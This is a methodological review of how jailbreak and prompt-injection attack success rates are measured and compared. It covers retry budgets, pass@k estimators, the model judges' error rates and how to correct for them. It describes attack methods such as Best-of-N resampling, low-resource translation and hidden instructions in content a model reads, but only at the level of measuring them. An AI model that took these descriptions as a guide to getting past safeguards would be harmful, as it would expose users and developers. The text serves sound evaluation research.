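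Some papers start from their data and report the smallest equivalence margin it would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the results "exclusion bounds", meaning that they rule out larger effects without declaring the remaining ones negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) asks whether equivalence should be a test at all when nobody can defend a particular margin. A defence paper in that position can still report the interval. If it reports that "the change in usefulness was between −2.5 and 1.5 points", a developer who can tolerate a 3-point loss and one who can tolerate only a 1-point loss can each judge whether the defence is acceptable.

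## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense only if both estimate the same kind of quantity, and often they don't. One paper may allow the attack a single try per prompt, while another counts a prompt as a success if any of 50 tries works. A significance test on the two rates could return a tiny p-value even if the extra tries caused the whole difference. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the conditions under which such comparisons are meaningful.

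### The argument, premise by premise

1. People use success rates as evidence for a claim about attacks or models in general, not only about the tested prompts.
2. Each rate estimates an attack success probability, which depends on the harmful goals, the success criterion and the attack conditions. The conditions include what the attacker knows and how many tries they get.
3. The comparison that matters is therefore between the two probabilities. If they answer different questions, more data won't help. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence.
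4. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability, which means that the test prompts represent the goals and the judge's labels match the success criterion.

The rates can support the claim if the last two requirements hold. Medical researchers would reject a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, no matter how many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack papers regularly make similar comparisons.

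Ranking two attacks requires a little less than valid measurement. A judge that makes the same errors at the same rates on both attacks shrinks the gap between their measured success rates but usually keeps their order. But few papers check whether the error rates are the same.

Using the same procedure for two measurements is neither sufficient nor necessary for them to measure the same thing. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark, that benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the new version as in the old one. But a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, with the same definition of toxicity for both.

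Attack conditions can matter more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate within 200 tries was 78.6%. Comparing one of these figures with another company's result from the other setting would reveal very little about either model.

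### Counting rules

An attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals an attack achieves at least once, rather than the share of tries that succeed. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts, each with a different goal, ten times each, and 50 of the prompts succeed exactly once. The attack worked on 5% of tries but on 50% of prompts, and a paper could call either figure its ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

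The one-try rate is the share of prompts on which a single try succeeds. Success within K tries counts a prompt if at least one of K tries succeeds. Papers that test several variants of an attack use further rules:

| Counting rule | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|
| One try | The chance that a single try succeeds on a new prompt |
| Success within K tries | The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds on a new prompt |
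| Any variant | The chance that at least one of a fixed set of variants succeeds on a new prompt |
| Best variant, new prompts | The success rate of one chosen variant on prompts that played no part in choosing it |
| Best variant, same prompts | The highest rate that any variant reaches on the prompts used to choose it |

If five variants each work on a different fifth of the prompts, the any-variant rate is 100% and the best variant's rate is 20%. Papers have called both rates "Top-1". *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that if only the best variant is reported, a developer may block it and miss prompts that remain vulnerable to the others.

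The last rule in the table also inflates the result through selection. If 20 variants all have a true success rate of 30% and their results are independent, the best of them will score about 42% on average on a set of 50 prompts. On new prompts, that variant would average 30%.

### 392 tries against one

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and 0.31 for an established attack. They concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack collected 392 replies to every prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to label. The established attack got one reply per prompt.

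If a prompt has a chance p of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a p = 1% chance of success, the probability of 392 failures in a row is 0.99³⁹², or about 0.02, so the prompt succeeds at least once with probability 0.98. Even at p = 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is 0.32, about what the established attack achieved in one try. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a chance of under 0.6% per try would produce the reported 0.89.

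We can't tell from these two rates whether the new attack is better or worse than the established one. The established attack built 500 successive versions of each prompt and used only the last. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of those versions and counting a success if any of them works.

Their own experiment on 100 prompts shows how much the counting rule matters. Raising the temperature left the one-try success rate mostly flat, at around 20%, but increased the rate of success within 49 tries. This happened because some prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. If a prompt's chance rises from 0 to 2%, the one-try average barely changes, but the prompt will succeed within 49 tries 63% of the time.

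### The repeated-sampling baseline

Attack papers usually include a baseline, the success rate of the harmful prompts with no attack. If the attack gets K tries, the unmodified prompts should get K tries too.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 tries per prompt but trying the unmodified prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts to that model 50 times each, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. This reduced the best attack's apparent advantage from 57 percentage points to 5. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on this model.

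The Wilson interval for the 83% success rate is 77% to 88%, but the two teams used different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues say the figures are not directly comparable, although they expect the judges to agree in most cases. Some of the 160 prompts were also harmless, which makes success easier with or without an attack. The result is therefore a strong reason to require the baseline, but it does not prove that the best attack adds nothing.

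A later experiment found a similar effect on other prompts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 replies per request it was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put it at about 42%. (Some of the spread comes from judge errors, which accumulate over many tries.)

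A 0% success rate with one try per request is compatible with a 50% success rate with 100 tries per request. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per try, about half of them would succeed within 100 tries, but trying 50 requests once each would still produce no successes 70% of the time.

### Estimating success within k tries

Researchers who have run n tries on a prompt can estimate success within any smaller number of tries, k. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used it for programming problems under the name pass@k. If c of the n tries succeeded, the estimate for that prompt is

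1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all the ways to pick k of the n tries, and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures. The formula is therefore the share of possible sets of k tries that include a success. The average over prompts is the estimated rate.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five tries, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

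Putting the observed rate of 20% into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. This "plug-in" method gives estimates that are too low on average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) attributes the bias to the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. An observed rate below the true one therefore lowers the estimate by more than an observed rate equally far above the true one raises it. For a prompt with a true 20% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 67%. Over many repetitions with ten tries each, the plug-in method averages 59%, while the other estimator averages 67%.

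The estimator is unbiased. If each try fails independently with probability 1 − p, any particular set of k tries contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of the C(n, k) sets that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k. Subtracting this share from 1 gives an estimate with expected value 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds.

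An unbiased estimate for one prompt can still be very imprecise. With ten tries and k = 5, the estimate is 0 with no successes, 0.50 with one and 0.78 with two. Averaging over many prompts makes the overall estimate more precise.

The formula has limits that papers sometimes overlook:

- It needs at least k tries on every prompt. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer.
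- It assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attack that revises each try in the light of the last reply violates this, so researchers have to run it for the full k tries and count the result directly.
- It assumes that n was fixed in advance. If researchers stop at the first success, they should instead report the share of prompts that had succeeded by try k.

Some studies measure reliability, meaning how often an attack succeeds on all k tries. If c of n observed tries succeed, the estimator for this is C(c, k)/C(n, k). The plug-in method, which raises the observed rate c/n to the power k, gives estimates that are too high on average.

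### A curve over budgets

A single success rate describes an attack at one budget, and which of two attacks has the higher rate can depend on the budget. Suppose attack A has a 5% chance of success per try on every prompt, while attack B has a 60% chance on a fifth of the prompts and never works on the rest.

| Tries per prompt | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
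| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

A paper would rank B first if it reported only the one-try rate, but A first if it reported the ten-try rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack with the lower one-try rate was ahead within 15 tries.

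The table also shows why an average one-try rate can't be converted into a rate for K tries. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K holds for each prompt separately, and applying it to the average overestimates the K-try rate whenever p differs between prompts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one try, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. Applying the formula to the 4.7% would have predicted 38% within 10 tries and 99% within 100.

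On *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, retrying added much less. The attack success rate rose from 46.0% with one run to 55.0% within four, whereas converting the one-run rate would have given 91%. In most test cases, the attack apparently worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied how attack success rises with the number of tries on 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average success rate over prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success on each try. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than the other models'.

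Researchers who have n tries on each prompt can plot the success rate at k tries for every k from 1 to n without running more. To add intervals, they bootstrap the prompts, keeping all tries on a prompt together, and recompute the curve for each resample. To compare two attacks on the same prompts, they use the same resamples for both and plot the difference between the curves. Bootstrap intervals are unreliable on small sets of prompts, but at k = n each prompt is either a success or a failure, so a Wilson interval works there.

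The interval holds for each budget separately, so searching the curve for the widest gap will overstate the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends choosing the budgets before the evaluation and reporting the results as a sequence with confidence intervals.

Extending the curve beyond the data requires an assumption about prompts that have not yet succeeded. Feng and colleagues assume that success chances follow a Beta distribution. In the version they prefer, the predicted rate within N tries is

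1 − (1 − observed rate within n tries) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how many prompts have chances close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them. Using 100 tries per prompt to predict success within 1,000, they report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

The prediction is sensitive to α. If the success rate within 100 tries is 60%, the predicted rate within 1,000 is 84% when α is 0.4 and 75% when α is 0.2. A Beta distribution also implies that every prompt will eventually succeed. If 30% of prompts can never succeed, the true success rate levels off at 70%, and 100 failed tries can't distinguish a prompt with no chance from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try.

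### Attackers do retry

Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of tries, so success within many tries measures risk more faithfully than success on a single try. This is a good reason to report success within K tries, and Chouldechova and colleagues could accept it without changing their argument. The number of tries is one of the attack conditions, so a rate for K tries is a legitimate estimand, and two such rates can be compared if both use the same K.

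The right number of attempts, K, depends on the threat. Someone who has downloaded an open model can retry indefinitely, but an attacker who hides an instruction in an email may get only one try before the recipient notices.

Two attacks can make the same number of tries but differ in effort, since some attacks call other models to prepare each try. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. The second attack led by 64% to 32% when it could use up to 25 replies per request and the first could use only one. When both could use at most five, the first led by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The experiment also had no repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting limits on replies, stopping rules and calls to helper models, along with results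 at several budgets.

A comparison with unequal budgets can still support a conclusion if the side with more tries has the lower rate, because the success rate within K tries can't fall as K grows. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% with one try for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Opus 5 had the lower rate on that benchmark at every budget from 1 to 15 tries, before allowing for sampling error. Sol's rate within 15 tries was 20.0%. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the attack with more tries had the higher rate, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

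Readers can rarely make such comparisons across companies. A table by VentureBeat shows that Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at several budgets, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for prompt injection. If companies released the outcome of every attempt, readers could compute the success rate for any budget up to the number of attempts made.

### Showing that a failure exists

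Some red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is done to show that a failure can happen so that the developer can fix it, not to measure anything. One example is enough for that, provided someone checks that it really is a failure. Such work needs no rate, interval or representative prompts, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their conditions.

Failed attempts can't show that a system is secure. Willison (2026) noted that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts in one test were no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, the upper Wilson limit on the success rate would be about 0.06% per attempt, but that limit would apply only to further attempts of the same kind.

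An existence claim, such as "this model can be broken", becomes a claim about rates when it is used to compare two systems. Suppose red-teamers make 20 tries on each of two models and break only one. If both models had the same 5% chance of failure per try, exactly one would break in 46% of such tests. The red-teamers have shown that one model can fail, but they have very little evidence that the other is safer.

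## How often are model judges wrong about attack success?

Model judges' error rates vary. In 2026 comparisons with human annotators, the disagreement rate was often between 2% and 19% of outputs. Among outputs that a judge flags as successful attacks, the share of errors can be far higher, and it varies with the attack and the model under test. The same judge can therefore give different success rates to two attacks that succeed equally often.

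### The expected judged rate

Consider a test with one output per prompt, and let θ be the share of outputs that truly meet the success criterion. The judge flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags some of the harmless outputs, which make up 1 − θ of the total. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge passes, so its false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. Adding the correct flags to the false ones gives

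expected judged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into a straight line:

expected judged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, J is 0.8:

| True rate | Expected judged rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

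This judge overstates low attack success rates and understates high ones. A defence that stopped every attack would still seem to let 10% through. At a true rate of 50%, the false positives and false negatives cancel out, although one label in ten is wrong.

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, the judged gap between them is J times the true gap. If its errors differ, it can create a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the judged rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

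| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected judged rate | 46% | 60% |

For A, the judged success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge misses more of A's harmful outputs and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Reporting only "80% accuracy" would hide this difference, so researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and attack.

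### Unequal errors in practice

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified the distinctive safe answers of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as compliance, but rarely made that error with other models. In results from the same source, a rule-based judge gave an attack a higher success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%) than on Claude Haiku (24%), while a ChatGPT judge gave it a lower rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36%) than on Claude Haiku (64%).

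*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two popular judges on about 5.27 million outputs from ten attacks and 25 models. The judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, gave lower success rates than HarmBench's judge. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could affect rankings more than a constant difference in strictness would.

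Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Sonnet's as safe, a significant difference (p = 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Most of the apparent gap arose because the judge understated Sonnet's safety by 11 points and o1's by 4.5. Both p-values are rough, because they read the judge's results off a chart and used an unpaired test even though both models received the same prompts.

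The choice of judge can also determine which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. Translating requests into languages with little training text succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% under a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% under a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The translation attack ranked first under the first two judges and last under the third.

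Some of those errors are easy to identify. Of 50 replies from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. But the classifier was not always more lenient than Qwen3. It found no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 gave that attack a 37.3% success rate. Part of the disagreement may arise because a separate model chose which reply the classifier saw.

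Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model. One attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across three small open models used as judges.

The wording of a harmful reply can also affect whether a judge detects it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of outputs could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data set. A model or attack that changes the tone of replies can therefore change the measured success rate without changing how much harmful content it produces.

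### False positives over many tries

A small false-positive rate can greatly inflate an attack's reported success rate when the attack gets many tries and needs only one flag to count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one flag among 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attack that never worked would therefore have a reported success rate of 63% with 100 tries per prompt. With 10,000 tries per prompt, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce the same result.

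A judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which usually makes false successes accumulate more slowly over repeated tries. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of replies on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, for an average of 1%. After 100 tries, nearly every prompt in that tenth has a false flag, so the false success rate is about 10% instead of 63%.

Missed successes matter less as the number of tries grows, because the judge has to flag only one of a prompt's harmful replies for the attack to count as a success. More tries therefore tend to shift the errors towards overstating success. Beyer and colleagues recommend accounting for the false-positive rate in significance tests of many-try attacks, and checking flagged replies by hand where possible.

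*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to target a human check of the judge. Two people regraded 400 outputs that the judge had flagged. For attacks with many tries, they regraded outputs from runs in which the judge had flagged only one reply, because a single false positive in such a run makes a failed attack count as a success.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

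*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, claims that judges in attack evaluations perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". It used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sent the requests unmodified and with four attacks, including Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request.

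People scored 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

The main comparison covers 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's text gives the judges' average accuracy as 57%, but a figure caption gives 53%. On unmodified requests, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.

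Changing the threshold for flagging an output did not solve the problem. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The paper also corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of attacks it flagged as successful that really were. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add successes the judge missed, so *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which made a similar correction, describes its results as a lower bound.

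The headline result depends on how the researchers chose the outputs. People labelled only outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however accurate it was on all outputs. Any judge that makes similar decisions would also score close to 50%. The accuracy figures show that the four judges could hardly separate true successes from false ones among these flagged outputs, but not that they are wrong about half of all the outputs an attack produces.

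We can't estimate StrongREJECT's miss rate from the labels either, because nobody labelled the outputs it had judged to be failed attacks. The researchers chose this design because most attempts end in obvious refusals, and labelling those would have used up their budget.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the opposite percentages. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also says that the number of outputs fell with each step from score 1 to score 5. The three harmful scores therefore can't make up more than 60% of the total.

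Only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were correct, even though the human criterion counted partial compliance as harmful. This finding is better supported than the headline result because measuring precision requires labels only for flagged outputs. The exact figure depends on how many outputs came from each attack.

A judge with a precision of 22% can still have very high overall accuracy. Suppose 300 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It correctly flags 270 harmful replies and wrongly flags 997 harmless ones, so its precision is 21%, but it labels 99% of all replies correctly. A judge can therefore do well in an ordinary validation and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports for an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

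The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flags is correct is 71%. But flags on the same request may all come from the same mistake, so having a person read the replies is safer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that human ratings of harm stayed flat as attacks refined their prompts. That comparison excludes refusals, so an attack could still have turned many refusals into harmful replies without making the flagged replies any worse.

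### Newer judges against human labels

Developers of early safety judges reported high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that the papers introducing Llama Guard (2023) and HarmBench (2024) used fixed test sets that did not include the unusual outputs attacks produce. Several 2026 papers tested judges, usually general-purpose models, on outputs from their own attacks, and most found that the judges did far better than chance.

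In *RedDarwin* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95 of 100 outputs and with another on 96. The Wilson interval for 95 out of 100 is 89% to 98%. *DoubtProbe* (2026) compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts and chose GPT-4o, an older model that agreed with that vote 98.3% of the time. That figure is slightly optimistic because *DoubtProbe* used the same labels to pick the best judge and to measure its accuracy.

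Agreement was lower in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), where GPT-5-mini agreed with two annotators on 82.3% and 81.2% of 288 outputs. The annotators agreed with each other on only 76.0%, and the paper treats this lower figure as evidence that the judge is reliable. But when two annotators give different yes-or-no labels, any judge must agree with exactly one of them. Even a judge that matched every label the annotators shared would average only 88% agreement with them. The reported figures imply that GPT-5-mini matched the annotators on about 92% of the outputs where they agreed. Its accuracy on the other 24% can't be measured until someone decides which annotator was right.

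*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports both kinds of error for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. The judge wrongly flagged 12 of 135 safe outputs (8.9%) and missed 19 of 240 unsafe ones (7.9%). These errors almost cancelled out, giving 233 successes where people counted 240. They would not cancel on a well-defended model, where the same error rates would make a true success rate of 5% appear as 13%.

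*ATTCK-R* (2026) checked three judges on 279 conversations and estimated a false-positive rate of 12% and a miss rate of 15%. From these rates it derives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for the success rate. The judged-rate equation gives an expected error of 0.12 − 0.27θ, where θ is the true success rate. This error is within 2.5 points only if θ is between about 35% and 54%. If θ were 10%, the judged rate would be about 9 points too high.

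Some papers compare only the total number of outputs that people and the model judge each labelled unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 outputs unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. With these totals, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 outputs.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests AI agents, checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures. Agreement was 94% for one judge and 98% for another, and every error was a false success. Since judged successes made up half of each sample, about 12% of the first judge's were wrong and 4% of the second's. The paper rightly warns that the judges may still miss some real successes, even though the check found no such cases.

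A judge that is accurate on one model's outputs may be less accurate on another's. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on outputs from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Some papers don't validate their judges before publishing. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models, states that it had not yet checked either of its judges against human labels.

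These validations don't refute *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because most of them used different judges and none was limited to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. A fairer test would run current judges on the same labelled outputs and then have people label a random sample of the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag.

### When judges agree

If two judges apply the same criterion and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Both may be wrong even when they agree. Combining judges removes errors only to the extent that they err on different outputs. If three judges each made independent errors on 20% of outputs, their majority verdict would be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all failed on the same outputs, it would be wrong 20% of the time.

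*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement among judges with a "concordance" score of 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that flag an output and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how divided they are. With four judges, the score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. For several harmful requests, the judges were consistently wrong even though the average score was close to 1.

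The paper also measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. On these outputs, the accuracy of three judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. A majority vote would not have helped, since the remaining judge usually made the same mistake.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two sources was safer. Adding apologetic phrases could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Panels of judges were more robust and agreed better with people, but even the best panels remained sensitive to such phrases.

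Requiring every judge to flag an output before counting it as a success reduces false successes but increases missed ones. If two judges each have a 10% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate, with independent errors, the combined false-positive rate is 1% and the combined miss rate is 19%. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) used this rule with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that the attacks ranked in the same order under either judge alone, when both had to flag an output, and when one flag was enough. The ranking could still be wrong if both judges favour the same attack.

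Less variation between judges doesn't prove accuracy either, since judges that never flagged anything would agree perfectly. Davis and colleagues therefore tested their method for both variation between judges and error against human labels. Their judge reconstructs the request from the reply alone. It then checks whether the reconstruction matches the original request better than similar decoys do. This cut the 82-point range for one attack to 12 points, and the method had the lowest average error against human labels. However, it misses successful attacks whose replies give too little information to reconstruct the request.

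### What human labels need

Whether a judge is wrong depends on the definition of attack success, which varies between papers. *RedDarwin* counts only the top score on a five-point scale, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts the top three scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* also counts partial compliance as harmful, and adopted this rule after the judge's results were known. A reply that gives some harmful detail with heavy warnings could therefore count as a failure in the first paper and a success in the other two.

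Annotators need a written criterion for such cases before they start, covering whether partial answers count and whether harmful-looking instructions count if they would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its annotators to judge the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that didn't work could still count as harmful. A judge that looks for usable information would disagree with those labels, but it would not necessarily be wrong.

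At least two people should label each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. In *ATTCK-R*, two annotators settled their disagreements through discussion, which is a reasonable way to produce final labels. But a paper should also report how often the annotators disagreed beforehand, because discussion can hide how unclear the criterion was. If 5% of the final labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will appear only 95% accurate.

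Raw agreement can also be high because one label is common. If 95% of outputs are refusals, a judge that never flags anything will match the human labels 95% of the time. A full table of human labels against the judge's labels, reported separately for each model and attack, shows both false positives and false negatives.

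## How should a rate based on a model judge be corrected and reported?

A paper that uses a model judge should report the raw judged rate, a rate corrected for the judge's errors, and an interval that allows for uncertainty about those errors. The correction needs a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses this set to estimate the judge's error rates, then adjusts the raw rate for them. Prediction-powered inference estimates the rate from the human labels and uses the judge's labels to make that estimate more precise. It usually gives a narrower interval than Rogan-Gladen, but the calibration set must be a random sample of the outputs under test.

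### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The expected judged rate p rises in a straight line with the true rate θ: it equals the false-positive rate plus Youden's J times θ. Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

where q₀ is the judge's specificity, q₁ is its sensitivity and J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. The formula subtracts the false positives expected if every output were harmless, then divides by J. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It works only if J is above zero, which means, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, that the judge must do better than random guessing.

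Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, and the judge classifies 95 of the harmful and 85 of the harmless outputs correctly. Its sensitivity is 0.95, its specificity is 0.85 and J is 0.80. If the judge flags 60 of 100 new outputs, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.80, or 56%. If it flags 20 of 100, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.80, or 6%.

Three estimated quantities go into the formula, and each adds uncertainty. A small error in p changes the result by 1/J times as much, an error in q₀ by (1 − θ)/J times and an error in q₁ by −θ/J times. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its quantity and adding the results gives

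variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of test outputs and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration outputs. For the interval, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that works better in small samples. It adds one correct and one wrong verdict to each half of the calibration set, adds about two successes and two failures to the test outputs, and shifts the centre slightly.

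| Judge's flags | Wilson interval, ignoring judge errors | Corrected rate | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% | 56% | 43% to 69% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | 6% | 0% to 19% |

In the second case, the data are consistent with an attack that never works, although the uncorrected interval starts at 13%. Judging more outputs would narrow the corrected interval only to a limited extent, because the specificity would still be estimated from the same 100 harmless outputs. With 2,000 flags on 10,000 outputs, the corrected interval would still run from 0% to 13%.

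Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at 21 true rates, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

The estimator can also return an impossible value. If the judge above flagged only 10 of 100 outputs, the estimate would be −6%. Researchers should report this as 0%, but a result far below zero suggests that the judge's error rates on the test outputs differ from those on the calibration set.

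### Why multiplying by precision fails

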